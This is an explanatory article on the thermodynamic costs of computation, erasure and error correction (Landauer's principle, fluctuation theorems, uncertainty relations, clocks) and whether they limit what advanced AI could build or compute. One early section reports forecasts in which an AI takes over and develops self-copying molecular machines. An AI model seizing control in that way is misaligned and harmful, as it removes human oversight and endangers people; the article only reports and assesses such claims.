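# Thermodynamic costs of reliable computation and error correction, and whether they limit what AI could physically do

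## Heat, entropy and the two claims at stake

Thermodynamics is the branch of physics that deals with heat, work and the direction in which processes run. Since the mid-twentieth century, physicists have also applied it to information, including how bits are stored, erased, copied and protected from errors. Some of these operations require a minimum amount of energy, though the conditions under which each minimum applies differ. The amounts are tiny for a single bit. They matter because the same minimums apply to living cells and computer chips, and because some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) involve machines that would run much closer to the minimum than present technology does.

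The subject grew out of a puzzle that James Clerk Maxwell posed in 1867. He imagined a being, now called Maxwell's demon, that works a trapdoor between two chambers of gas, letting fast molecules into one and slow molecules into the other. One chamber warms and the other cools although nobody has done any work, which seems to break the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists took more than a century to find the flaw (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025, *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*). The demon has to keep a record of the molecules, and erasing that record releases heat. Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, gives the minimum heat released by erasing a bit.

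### Temperature and kT

The molecules of any warm object move at random, and temperature measures how much energy that motion carries. In equilibrium, each independent way of moving has an average energy of ½kT if its energy grows with the square of a speed or a displacement, as it does for a flying molecule or a stretched spring. Here T is the absolute temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts kelvins into joules. The constant is exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, according to the *SI unit* page on the kelvin from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

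At 300 K, a warm room, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.026 electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt). A gas molecule can move in three directions, so its average energy of motion is 1.5 kT, about 0.04 electronvolts. Schwartz (2021), in *Lecture 4* of a Harvard course on statistical mechanics, compares this with the roughly 13 electronvolts it typically takes to excite an electron in an atom. Heat at room temperature is far too weak to do that, but it can shake a small machine or flip a badly protected bit.

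### A bit in a double well

The simplest physical model of a bit is a particle in a landscape with two valleys separated by a hill. The bit is 0 when the particle is in the left valley and 1 when it is in the right. Landauer used this model in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), and physicists still use it because they can build it.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, stored a bit in the position of a silica bead one micrometre in radius, suspended in water. A laser beam jumped between two spots about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, which created two potential wells for the bead. Increasing the laser power raised the barrier between the wells. With a barrier of about 2.2 kT, the bead hopped from one well to the other roughly every 10 seconds. With a barrier of more than 8 kT, the typical wait was about 3,000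 seconds, so a less than fourfold increase in the barrier made the bit about 300 times more stable.

The reason is the Boltzmann factor, exp(−E/kT), which gives the relative probability that thermal motion will supply an energy E. Going from 2.2 to 8 kT changes it by a factor of e^5.8, or about 330, close to what the experimenters saw. (The match is partly luck, since 8 kT was only a lower limit on the barrier and the stronger laser also made the wells stiffer.)

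The exponential comes from counting. A microstate is one complete arrangement of all the molecules in a system, and statistical mechanics starts from the postulate that an isolated system in equilibrium is equally likely to be in any of its microstates. Let Ω(U) be the number of microstates open to the water when the water has energy U. If the bead is to gain an energy E, the water must lose it, and the number drops from Ω(U) to Ω(U − E). The probability of finding the bead at that higher energy drops in the same proportion. Schwartz defines temperature through the rate at which the logarithm of Ω grows with energy:

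d(ln Ω)/dU = 1/kT

The water is so much larger than the bead that this rate hardly changes when E leaves it. So ln Ω falls by E/kT, and

Ω(U − E)/Ω(U) = exp(−E/kT).

As Schwartz points out, the result is the same however the system stores the energy. It also applies to electrons behind a barrier in a chip and to molecules in a binding site. But it holds only for a system in equilibrium, and it doesn't cover a separate source of error, which is that an electron can tunnel through a thin barrier without climbing it.

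Calculating an error rate from the factor also requires the number of crossing attempts the particle makes per second. The last column below assumes a trillion, a plausible order of magnitude for something as light as an atom.

| Barrier E | Energy at 300 K | exp(−E/kT) | Chance per attempt | Typical wait at 10¹² attempts per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kT | 0.026 eV | 0.37 | 1 in 2.7 | 3 picoseconds |
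| 10 kT | 0.26 eV | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 22,000 | 22 nanoseconds |
| 20 kT | 0.52 eV | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 490 million | 0.5 milliseconds |
| 40 kT | 1.03 eV | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.7 days |

A barrier of 1 kT does little to prevent accidental flips, but each further 2.3 kT makes them ten times rarer. The laser-trapped bead makes an effective attempt to cross the barrier about once a second, so 20 kT would hold it for about fifteen years. An atom making a trillion attempts a second would need about 48 kT to last as long, only 28 kT more.

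The height of the barrier is one example of a bit energy, the energy barrier or energy difference that holds a bit in place. A barrier uses no energy just by being there, and a particle moved slowly over it can give back on the way down the energy it took on the way up. How much energy is lost depends on how the bit changes state.

### Entropy, free energy and dissipation

Entropy is k times the logarithm of the number of microstates, S = k ln Ω. Loosely, it measures how much more one would need to learn to know a system's exact state. For the double-well bit, we can ignore the particle's motion within each valley because it is the same on both sides. The bit then has entropy k ln 2 if the particle is equally likely to be in either valley, and zero if it is certainly in the left one.

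The second law sets a condition on the total. When a system releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, the entropy of the surroundings rises by Q/T. Adding the system's own change gives the entropy production, for which de Oliveira Junior and colleagues write Σ:

Σ = ΔS + Q/T ≥ 0

A process with Σ = 0 is reversible, so running it backwards would restore both the system and its surroundings. A process with Σ > 0 is irreversible. The system's entropy can fall, as it does when water freezes, if the system releases enough heat to raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much.

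Free energy, F = U − TS, is the part of a system's energy that can become work at a fixed temperature, where U now stands for the system's own energy. A copy of the bit that is certainly in state 0 has the same energy as a copy that is equally likely to be in either state, but its entropy is lower by k ln 2. Its free energy is therefore higher by kT ln 2, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.

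That difference can be used to extract work. Leo Szilard's version of the demon is a box that holds a single gas molecule. Someone who knows which half of the box the molecule is in can slide in a wall and let the molecule push it into the empty half. As the gas expands, it draws kT ln 2 of heat from its surroundings and turns it into work. Afterwards the molecule could be anywhere in the box, so the earlier knowledge of its position is no longer useful.

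In the other direction, raising a system's free energy by ΔF takes an average amount of work W of at least ΔF. The excess is the dissipation, free energy irrecoverably lost as heat. Since energy is conserved, W = ΔU + Q, and a line of algebra links dissipation to entropy production:

W − ΔF = TΣ

Suppose one valley lies 20 kT above the other and the particle drops into the lower one. If nothing captures the energy, all 20 kT dissipates as heat. If an outside mechanism slowly lowers the upper valley with the particle still in it, the mechanism recovers nearly all of the 20 kT as work. The particle's initial and final energies are the same in both cases.

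Heat and dissipation are therefore different. An ideal, very slow erasure of a random bit releases kT ln 2 of heat, but it also lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, so the two terms in Σ cancel and nothing is dissipated. A machine that runs steadily returns to the same condition each cycle, so its own entropy does not change and all the heat it gives off is dissipation. For a 100-watt device at 300 K, that is about 2.4 × 10²² kT per second.

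### Two claims about advanced AI

One claim is that a capable AI could build precise molecular-scale machines, perhaps including some that copy themselves. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from algae, solar-powered factories about a micrometre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that biology is far from the physical limits of strength and energy efficiency, and that a superhuman designer could replace protein with materials such as diamond. They put the energy of a carbon–carbon bond at about half an attojoule (about 120 kT at room temperature), and the forces that fold proteins at a tenth of that or less. The takeover story in their book does not depend on such machines. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that superhuman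 AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of taking over invention. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her and objects that almost nobody works out how hard such technologies are to develop.

The other claim is that AI could run vastly more computation than exists today. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that chips could do about a million times more work per joule before they reach Landauer's limit. It estimates a further factor of about 100,000 from building more chips with energy captured on Earth, and another factor of a billion from capturing all the sun's output.

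### How tight the limits are

People who take these scenarios seriously disagree about how much thermodynamics can contribute. In an online discussion in 2023, someone with training in both engineering and physics asked for a theory that would set tighter limits on nanomachines. The questioner thought the familiar limits, such as the maximum efficiency of a heat engine, were too loose to exclude almost anything of interest. The example given was bacteria, which are better nanomachines than any that people can build. No single strain has ever overrun the Earth, but it is unclear whether thermodynamics, the chemistry of carbon or competition has prevented it. One reply was that Landauer's principle already shows why nanotechnology cannot be radically better than life, reversible computing aside. Another pointed to stochastic thermodynamics.

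The appeal to Landauer's principle is hasty, because the principle sets a minimum on the heat released by erasing information, and a machine might be stronger or faster than a cell without erasing any less. The principle is a weak guide even for computers. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2024), call the bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers", because a device can reach it only if its designer can use any physical process. Real computers have to finish on time, and they repeat the same steps on each clock cycle.

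Stochastic thermodynamics is a better candidate. *Stochastic thermodynamics, fluctuation theorems, and molecular machines* (Seifert, 2012) describes it as a framework that extends work, heat and entropy production to individual trajectories of small systems, such as the path of a single bead. The framework covers systems that change quickly and are far from equilibrium, and it sets lower bounds on the entropy a system must produce to achieve a given speed or precision. These tighter bounds require extra assumptions. The earliest bound on precision, for example, assumes a steady state, so it may not apply to a machine that operates differently.

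It therefore matters which kind of limit someone is invoking. A physical-law bound holds, under stated conditions, for every device that obeys known physics. Σ ≥ 0 is the simplest example. A device-class bound holds only for devices built or driven in a particular way. Wolpert and colleagues describe one such bound, under which a machine that repeats an identical physical process must produce entropy in every repetition while the statistics of its states are still changing. This bound applies to all clocked digital computers, but a designer could in principle build a computer without a clock. An engineering estimate is a judgement about what known materials, methods and budgets will allow, and a new invention can overturn it.

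A single forecast can mix all of these. Forethought allows about a 200-fold gain in efficiency within the current way of making chips, an engineering estimate about one class of device. Its million-fold figure rests on a physical-law bound that applies only to operations that erase information, and Forethought has to guess that one arithmetic operation erases about ten bits. Forethought's projection for chip production on Earth assumes, among other things, that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold.

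Whether a bound restricts a real technology depends on what it assumes, whether any device can reach it, and how far existing devices are from it. Landauer's principle assumes that information is erased. Bérut and colleagues found that their bead's average heat fell to the bound only as the erasures became very slow. Wolpert and colleagues estimate that the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, is within a factor of ten of the bound for the simple decoding it does, while by Forethought's figures, chips are more than a million times above it. Because that gap is so wide, the principle will not stop chips from improving for a long time, but the gap is not evidence that anyone knows how to close it.

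## What fluctuation theorems allow and forbid

The second law says that entropy production, Σ, is never negative on average, but it can be negative in a single run of a very small system. A bead in water can draw heat from the liquid and gain potential energy, and a molecular motor can step backwards. Fluctuation theorems give the exact odds of such reversals, so they are a natural place to look for limits on machines whose parts work with energies of a few kT.

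Physicists found these theorems in the early 1990s, in computer simulations of fluids under shear. *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (Cuneo, Jakšić and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bochkov and Kuzovlev had derived a closely related result in 1977. It went largely unnoticed, partly because experiments on the subject were difficult.

### From single steps to whole runs

A system jumps from state A to state B at a rate k₊ and back at a rate k₋. In equilibrium, jumps in both directions are equally frequent, so the ratio of the rates must equal the ratio of the Boltzmann factors, k₊/k₋ = exp((E_A − E_B)/kT). The energy difference is the heat Q that the forward jump releases, and Q/kT is the entropy this heat adds to the surroundings, in units of k.

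Local detailed balance extends this rule to systems that a force or a fuel keeps out of equilibrium. For every step,

ln(k₊/k₋) = entropy produced by the step, in units of k.

The heat now includes any work the force does during the step. A step that releases 3 kT of heat happens about 20 times as fast as its reverse. This rule holds if the surroundings stay in equilibrium at temperature T. It fixes only the ratio of the two rates, so both could be a thousand times higher without changing the entropy produced per step.

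A run is a chain of such steps. For given starting points, the probability of the run divided by the probability of its reverse is the product of the ratios for each step. The waiting times cancel because the system spends as long in each state in both directions. The product is exp(Q/kT), where Q is now the total heat released over the run. Seifert derives the same formula for a bead moving continuously through water.

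The starting points have probabilities of their own. Crooks (1999), in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation for free energy differences*, gives a state of probability p an entropy of −ln p, the information it takes to specify that state. Adding the change in this quantity to Q/kT gives σ, the entropy production of a single run in units of k. The run is then exp(σ) times as likely as its reverse, which has entropy production −σ. Adding up all the runs that share a value of σ gives the detailed fluctuation theorem:

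P(σ)/P(−σ) = exp(σ)

P(−σ) is a probability for the reverse process, in which an operator starts from the final conditions and runs the controls backwards. If Crooks's forward process is pushing a piston into a cylinder of gas, the reverse process is pulling it out at the same speed. For many machines that run steadily, the forward and reverse processes are the same, so both probabilities describe the same machine. Such a machine is 2.7 times as likely to produce one unit of entropy as to consume one, and 22,000 times as likely to produce ten as to consume ten.

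If the system starts in equilibrium, σ equals (W − ΔF)/kT, where W is the work done in that run. The theorem then becomes the Crooks relation, with F for forward and R for reverse:

P_F(W)/P_R(−W) = exp((W − ΔF)/kT)

Averaging exp(−σ) over the forward runs adds up the probabilities of all the reverse runs, which total 1. With angle brackets for an average over many runs,

⟨exp(−σ)⟩ = 1, or equivalently ⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩ = exp(−ΔF/kT).

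The second form is the Jarzynski relation, which Christopher Jarzynski published in 1997. It links the work done in a fast, wasteful process to a free energy difference, which is an equilibrium property.

The second law follows from ⟨exp(−σ)⟩ = 1. Since exp(−σ) is at least 1 − σ, its average is at least 1 − ⟨σ⟩, so ⟨σ⟩ ≥ 0, where ⟨σ⟩ is the Σ of the second law in units of k. The same equation shows that reversals must happen, because if most runs produced entropy and none consumed it, the average of exp(−σ) would be below 1.

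Crooks assumed random motion without memory, but Bochkov and Kuzovlev, and later Jarzynski, started from the deterministic laws of mechanics. For a system that begins in equilibrium, the theorems therefore count as bounds set by physical law. Steady states are harder to treat because, as Cuneo and colleagues explain, the proof for deterministic systems requires sufficiently chaotic motion, and the relation becomes exact only over very long times.

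### Pulling RNA apart

Collin, Ritort and colleagues (2005), in *Verification of the Crooks fluctuation theorem and recovery of RNA folding free energies*, tested the Crooks relation on single molecules. They attached a molecular handle to each end of a short strand of RNA that folds back on itself into a hairpin, and pulled with optical tweezers until the hairpin unfolded. Then they lowered the force at the same rate until it folded again. They calculated the work as the area under the curve of force against extension. They made 130 pulls with the force rising by 1.5 piconewtons per second, 380 at 7.5 and 700 at 20.

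At the middle speed, unfolding took 113.8 kT of work on average and refolding returned 106.6 kT. At the highest speed, unfolding took 115.7 kT and refolding returned 104.1 kT, so faster pulling wasted more work. The Crooks relation predicts that the histograms of unfolding and refolding work cross where W = ΔF, regardless of speed. They crossed at 110.3 ± 0.5 kT at all three speeds. After subtracting the energy used to stretch the handles and the loose strand, the team calculated the free energy of the hairpin as 62.8 kT, or 37.2 kilocalories per mole. Standard folding software predicted 38 kilocalories per mole.

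The spread of the data also fits the Crooks relation. If the work values follow a bell curve, the relation requires their variance to be twice the average dissipation, with energies measured in units of kT. At the middle speed, the variance was 6.9 and twice the average dissipation was 7.0. On a bell curve with these values, about one pull in eleven opens the hairpin with less work than its free energy.

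A harder test used a piece of bacterial ribosomal RNA in which three helices meet. Unfolding it dissipated 20 to 40 kT, and the histograms barely overlapped and no longer followed a bell curve. The logarithm of the probability ratio should still increase linearly with the work, with a slope of 1, and the measured slope was 1.06. Collin and colleagues thought their method would probably stop working above 100 kT of dissipation.

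Rare runs contribute much of these averages. Wimsatt, Saira and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing fluctuations in thermodynamic computing via time-reversal symmetries*, erased a bit 100,000 times in a superconducting circuit at half a kelvin and sorted the runs by whether the erasure succeeded. They found that successful runs supply only about half of the Jarzynski average, even when failures become extremely rare, because the reverse process starts with the bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only half of its runs retrace a success. The failed runs supply the rest, returning more work as they become rarer.

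### Small reversals and large ones

The average also limits how often large reversals can happen. Suppose a fraction P of runs consumes at least ζ units of entropy. Each of those runs contributes exp(ζ) or more to an average that equals 1, so

P(σ ≤ −ζ) ≤ exp(−ζ).

*Thermal Operations in general are not memoryless* (2020) proves the version for work line by line: the probability of completing a process with at least ε less work than the free-energy change ΔF is at most exp(−ε/kT). *Fully quantum fluctuation theorems* (2016) treats this as a bound on "second law violations", in quotation marks because the second law concerns the average work.

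For a machine whose steps each release 40 kT, the chance of a reversal that large is at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. At a million tries a second, one would occur at most about once in 7,500 years. A microjoule, roughly the energy needed to lift a milligram by ten centimetres, is 2.4 × 10¹⁴ kT at 300 K. The chance that heat from the room supplies that much energy in a single run is at most exp(−2.4 × 10¹⁴), a decimal point followed by about a hundred trillion zeros, and it would remain unlikely even with as many machines as could fit in the observable universe.

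Small reversals, in which a run takes less work than the free energy it gains, can be very common. In *Probabilistic work extraction on a classical oscillator beyond the second law*, Barros, Ciliberto and Bellon (2024) used a tiny flexible lever that thermal motion shook by about a nanometre. A fast electronic circuit pushed on the lever so that it moved as if in two valleys of unequal height. They then suddenly raised the upper valley, which increased the free energy but took no work if the lever was in the lower valley at that moment. In one series of 2,450 runs, the free energy rose by 0.13 kT, and 85% of the runs took no work. Another 14% required about 1.7 kT each, which brought the average work to 0.24 kT, above the 0.13 kT minimum that the second law sets for the average.

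With other settings, 95% of the runs took less work than the free energy gained. The shortfall in work had to be smaller, because the bound allows a 95% chance of a shortfall only if it is below about 0.05 kT. Most processes do not reach the bound. *Finite-time bounds on the probabilistic violation of the second law of thermodynamics* (Miller and Perarnau-Llobet, 2022) showed that a driven process lasting a time τ approaches the bound more slowly than 1/√τ.

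A machine that returns to its starting condition after each cycle has ΔF = 0. If it exchanges heat with only one bath, the Jarzynski relation then gives ⟨W⟩ ≥ 0, so the machine cannot deliver net work on average. It may deliver a little work in most cycles, as the lever experiment suggests, but over many cycles the rest consume at least as much work as those deliver.

### Feedback and the demon's bill

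All of this assumes that the operator settles the sequence of controls in advance. Maxwell's demon looks first and then decides. Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda extended the theory to cover this kind of feedback. For a system in contact with one heat bath, they found

⟨W⟩ ≥ ΔF − kT × I,

where I is the information that the measurement gives about the state of the system, in natural units. A perfect answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds has I = ln 2. That gives the kT ln 2 that Szilard's one-molecule engine can extract. If the answer is wrong one time in ten, I falls to 0.37 and the demon can gain at most 0.37 kT.

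The demon produces no net work, because measuring and then resetting its memory together require at least kT × I of work, as Sagawa and Ueda showed, and this at least cancels the gain. *Theory of Cross Phenomena and Their Coefficients Beyond Onsager Theorem* (2022) cites this result for the general point that apparent violations disappear once the controller's energy is counted.

In the lever experiment, a demon could check the lever each time and raise the upper valley only when that takes no work. This would happen in about 85% of checks and gain 0.13 kT each time, an average of 0.11 kT per check. But a record of yes-or-no answers that come out 85 to 15 has an entropy of 0.42 k per answer, so erasing it releases at least 0.42 kT of heat per answer, more than the demon gains. Barros and colleagues point out that the demon can release this heat somewhere else or at another time, which might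 keep a reaction cool. A designer of nanoscale machines could use this to move heat, but not to eliminate it.

Waiting for the right moment is also a form of feedback. Someone who acts only when a system first reaches a favourable state has used information about it, even if they record only the time. *Thermodynamic Cost of Random-Time Protocols* (2025) finds that ignoring the thermodynamic cost of this information leads to apparent violations of the second law.

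### The cost of steady output

A machine that almost never runs backwards may still run unevenly. The thermodynamic uncertainty relation, which Andre Barato and Udo Seifert proposed in 2015 for molecular processes in cells, puts a price on regularity. Let J be the total output of a machine over some period, such as the steps a motor has taken or the angle a clock hand has turned, and let Σ be the entropy produced over the same period in units of k. Then

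Var(J)/⟨J⟩² ≥ 2/Σ.

The left-hand side is the relative variance, which is 0.0001 for an output that varies by 1% from run to run, so Σ must be at least 20,000. At 300 K, that means releasing at least 20,000 kT of heat, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Reducing the variation to one part in a million raises the minimum to 2 × 10¹² kT, or about 8 billionths of a joule. The bound is negligible for any machine large enough to see, but a molecular motor that gets 20 kT from each portion of fuel would need at least a thousand portions to reduce its variation to 1%.

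A simple motor shows where the 2 comes from. It steps forward at a rate k₊ and back at a rate k₋, and each forward step produces A = ln(k₊/k₋) of entropy. After a time t it has moved (k₊ − k₋)t steps on average, with a variance of (k₊ + k₋)t, and has produced A(k₊ − k₋)t of entropy. Multiplying the relative variance by the entropy gives

A(k₊ + k₋)/(k₊ − k₋).

This product falls towards 2 as A gets small, so a motor comes close to the bound only if it takes nearly as many backward steps as forward ones. With A = 20 the product is 20, and 1% regularity takes 10,000 steps and produces 200,000 k of entropy, ten times the minimum. The extra entropy production prevents almost all backward steps.

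Physicists have proved the relation for systems that hop between separate states under local detailed balance, and for overdamped motion, in which friction is so strong that inertia can be ignored. Most molecular machines in water fit one of these descriptions. Since the relation also assumes a steady state, it is a device-class bound. Many of the speed limits that Wolpert and colleagues describe are also device-class bounds. Under these limits, entropy production must rise as the time allowed for a change, such as erasing a bit, gets shorter.

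### Clocks that beat the relation

A pendulum clock like the one Christiaan Huygens invented in 1656 can break the relation. *Classical Pendulum Clocks Break the Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation* (Pietzonka, 2021) models such a clock at a scale where thermal noise matters. A pendulum swings in equilibrium with its surroundings, and a weight pulls on a hand. Each time the pendulum passes its lowest point, a catch called an escapement lets the hand move one place. Heat makes the swings vary in size, but small swings take as long as larger ones, so the ticks stay fairly regular. Inertia keeps the pendulum moving without any driving, so only the steps of the hand produce entropy.

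If the ticks are perfectly regular and A = 5 for each step of the hand, the relative variance times Σ is 0.13, about a fifteenth of the supposed minimum of 2. Pietzonka found that the clock could violate the relation even with friction so strong that the pendulum completed barely one recognisable swing. But the product approaches zero only as A grows without limit, which means that either the entropy production becomes infinite or the hand stops.

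Two papers from late 2026 give formulas for how far the product in the uncertainty relation can fall below 2 in a good clock. *Universal Thermodynamic Law Governing Stochastic Pendulum Clocks* (Izumida, 2026) derives one for pendulums with light friction, and *Thermodynamic Structure of Electronic Timekeeping* (Ham, 2026) derives one for the oscillators in electronic devices. In the same units, the formulas are identical. The product is 1/(2Q²), where Q is the quality factor, a measure of how slowly a swinging object or circuit loses energy. With a quality factor of 10, the product is 0.005, 400 times below the uncertainty relation's minimum of 2. Izumida's simulations agree with the formula for light friction and depart from it as friction increases.

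At a fixed quality factor, making a clock drift half as fast doubles its entropy production. Ham considers a 1 GHz on-chip oscillator that stores a picojoule of energy. In one second it loses about 15 bits of information about its original timing and produces 2.4 × 10¹⁷ k of entropy, which corresponds to roughly a milliwatt of heat. The circuit loses its stored energy within nanoseconds, so the power supply has to keep replacing it.

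Quantum clocks may escape the uncertainty relation more completely. In *Autonomous quantum clocks*, Erker, Mitchison and colleagues (2016) studied a clock that runs on heat flowing between two baths and found that it had to give off more heat to keep better time. Under the uncertainty relation, a clock in which every part of the motion dissipates can tick at most Σ_tick/2 times before it is off by about one tick, where Σ_tick is the entropy produced per tick, so making the clock ten times as accurate raises the minimum entropy per tick tenfold.

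*Precision is not limited by the second law of thermodynamics* (Meier, Minoguchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a theoretical clock that does far better. A single packet of energy travels round a ring of linked quantum systems, and the clock ticks when the packet jumps from the last site back to the first. Only that jump produces entropy, and a longer ring makes the ticks more regular. The entropy is needed only to make backward jumps rare, and their rate falls exponentially as Σ_tick rises. In the paper's simulations, accuracy grew as the 1.31 power of the number of sites, while the entropy needed grew only as four times the logarithm of that number. Ten times the accuracy therefore requires about 7 k more entropy per tick.

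Nobody has built this clock. The simulations that included backward jumps went up to 200 sites and assumed the packet never leaks out. Meier and colleagues accept that with any leak, the advantage disappears beyond some maximum length, though they consider this a technical problem rather than a law of nature. *A Quantum Mechanical Pendulum Clock* (2025) also describes a model that beats the classical relation, and *Information-thermodynamic bounds on precision in interacting quantum systems* (2025) derives a replacement relation that allows exponential gains.

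Some apparent exceptions to the uncertainty relation come from leaving out part of the entropy a system produces. *Feedback-Enhanced Quantum Metrology and Clock Precision under Thermodynamic Uncertainty* (2026) models a clock with a controller that monitors and corrects it. The clock violates the relation if one counts only the heat that flows into the surroundings. It obeys a bound once one adds the entropy due to the controller, which includes ln 2 for each yes-or-no result the controller records and resets.

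Reading a clock can also produce much more entropy than running it. In *Entropic costs of the quantum-to-classical transition in a microscopic clock*, Wadhia, Meier and colleagues (2025) ran a clock at 0.18 kelvin in which single electric charges hopped through two tiny traps. The hopping produced about 60 k of entropy per tick, while the sensor that detected it produced between 10⁹ and 10¹¹ k. When the team removed the voltage that drove the charges, the clockwork stopped producing entropy, but the record of random hops could still be used to tell the time. Wadhia and colleagues conclude that measurement is the fundamental source of dissipation in timekeeping at this scale. However, their figures cover two kinds of readout, and a better sensor might produce much less entropy. The figures do show that a bound on the clockwork alone can leave out nearly all of the entropy produced.

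### Errors that are not reversals

Fluctuation theorems relate the probability of a step to that of its reverse, but many errors are not reversals. Suppose a machine can attach a molecule at the right site or at a neighbouring wrong one, and each attachment releases 40 kT. The theorems imply that both attachments are very hard to undo. They do not determine which happens more often, because local detailed balance fixes the ratio of attachment to detachment rates at each site, but not the relative rates of the two attachments. Pietzonka's escapement relies on the same freedom when it speeds up and slows down the hand's forward and backward steps together.

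*Cramér–Rao Inequality Generalizes the Equilibrium Energy Fluctuation–Response Relation to Nonequilibrium Steady States* (Liu, Chetrite and Barato, 2026) analyzes a simple model of an enzyme that picks between a right and a wrong molecule. At equilibrium, the ratio of wrong to right choices is the Boltzmann factor for ΔE, the extra energy of the wrong choice. Fuel can lower the ratio further by an amount that depends on the reaction rates, so choosing the right molecule doesn't take a fixed amount of fuel. Increasing ΔE also lowers the ratio, exponentially and without fuel.

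The theorems therefore set no general limit on accuracy. Anyone who argues that thermal noise rules out precise nanoscale machines has to show that real materials cannot provide large enough energy differences or suitable reaction rates.

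## Erasing and switching a bit reliably

Erasing a bit means setting it to a standard value, such as 0, whatever its previous value. By Landauer's principle, erasing a random bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum is almost the same for an eraser that fails once in a thousand tries as for one that never fails. But for a bit to be reliable, its bit energy must be many times larger than kT ln 2. The order and speed of the steps that change the bit determine whether the device loses that larger energy with each change.

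### Landauer's principle on the double well

Erasing a random bit lowers its entropy by k ln 2, so the second law requires the erasure to release at least kT ln 2 of heat, or 0.018 electronvolts at room temperature.

This argument proves that no eraser can do better, but it does not prove that any eraser can do as well. For that, take the particle in the double well and go through four steps, all of them very slow:

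1. Lower the barrier so that the particle can cross freely between the valleys.
2. Raise the right-hand valley by an energy E, so that the particle almost always sits in the left one.
3. Raise the barrier again to trap it there.
4. Lower the right-hand valley to its original height.

Moving the barrier takes almost no work, because the particle spends hardly any time on top of it. Raising the right-hand valley takes work only while the particle is in it. When that valley is at height x, the Boltzmann factor gives the particle a probability of 1/(1 + exp(x/kT)) of being there. Adding up the work as x goes from 0 to E gives

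kT[ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−E/kT))],

which approaches kT ln 2 once E is more than a few kT. The particle doesn't keep this energy. It repeatedly falls back into the left-hand valley and gives the energy to its surroundings as heat.

At the end of step 2 there is still a small probability ε = 1/(1 + exp(E/kT)) that the particle is on the right, and step 3 traps it there. In those runs, step 4 gives back the energy E. Subtracting εE from the work above leaves

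W = kT[ln 2 − h(ε)], where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε).

The function h is the binary entropy in natural units, the uncertainty that remains about the bit after an imperfect erasure. No procedure can use less work on average, so in general W ≥ kT[ln 2 − h(ε)]. Tolerating errors lowers the minimum to 0.64 kT for an error rate of 1% and 0.37 kT for 10%. At 50% it is zero, because nothing has been erased. As the error rate falls to zero, the minimum levels off at kT ln 2, the value for perfect erasure.

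The heat need not appear during the erasure. *Dissipationless Information Erasure and Landauer's Principle* describes an eraser whose two states differ in internal entropy. It can reset the bit without releasing net heat, but writing the next bit then releases heat. Over a cycle of writing and erasing, the total heat still matches the information lost.

### Energy held and energy lost

To reach an error of 10⁻¹⁵ by this method, E has to be kT ln(10¹⁵), or 34.5 kT. That is about 0.9 electronvolts, some 50 times kT ln 2. This figure is a bit energy, which is easy to mistake for the energy a reliable operation has to use, and the dispute over how efficient the brain is is partly about that distinction. The slow procedure raises the valley by the full 34.5 kT, but the last 30 kT take only about 0.01 kT of work on average, because by then the particle is almost never in the valley.

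If we swap the first two steps, the right-hand valley rises while the barrier is still high. A particle that starts on the right is trapped and rises with the valley to 34.5 kT. When the barrier comes down, the particle drops into the left-hand valley and all 34.5 kT becomes heat. This happens in half the runs, so the average work is 17.3 kT, 25 times as much as before, for the same error rate and bit energy. Going more slowly doesn't reduce the work, because the particle can't leave until the barrier falls.

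| Error ε | Height E of the raised valley | Work if the barrier falls first | Work if the valley rises first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 kT | 0.37 kT | 0.88 kT |
| 0.01 | 4.6 kT | 0.64 kT | 2.3 kT |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 kT | 0.69 kT | 6.9 kT |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 kT | 0.69 kT | 17.3 kT |
| 10⁻²⁶ | 59.9 kT | 0.69 kT | 29.9 kT |

A device therefore loses the bit energy only when its state drops to a lower energy in an uncontrolled way. Controls that let the particle settle at each stage avoid nearly all of that loss.

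### Controls that are the same in reverse

The high-dissipation procedure raises the valley, lowers the barrier, raises the barrier and lowers the valley. This sequence is the same when run backwards. Riechers, Boyd and colleagues (2019) proved in *Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing* that this symmetry makes the procedure dissipate so much energy, whatever the device is made of.

Their proof starts from the same fluctuation theorem that Crooks derived, which compares a process with its reverse under reversed controls. If the controls are symmetric in time, the reversed controls are simply the same operation again. The theorem then compares the probability that the operation turns a 1 into a 0 with the probability that the same operation turns a 0 into a 1. In a good eraser the first is close to 1 and the second is at most ε, so the average work for turning a 1 into a 0 is at least

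kT ln((1 − ε)/ε), or about kT ln(1/ε).

Half of random bits start as 1. When inputs of 0 and 1 have the same error rate ε, the average work is at least (½ − ε) kT ln((1 − ε)/ε), and the valley-first procedure achieves this minimum. At most kT ln 2 of this work remains as free energy in the erased bit. The rest, about ½ kT ln(1/4ε), is dissipated, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

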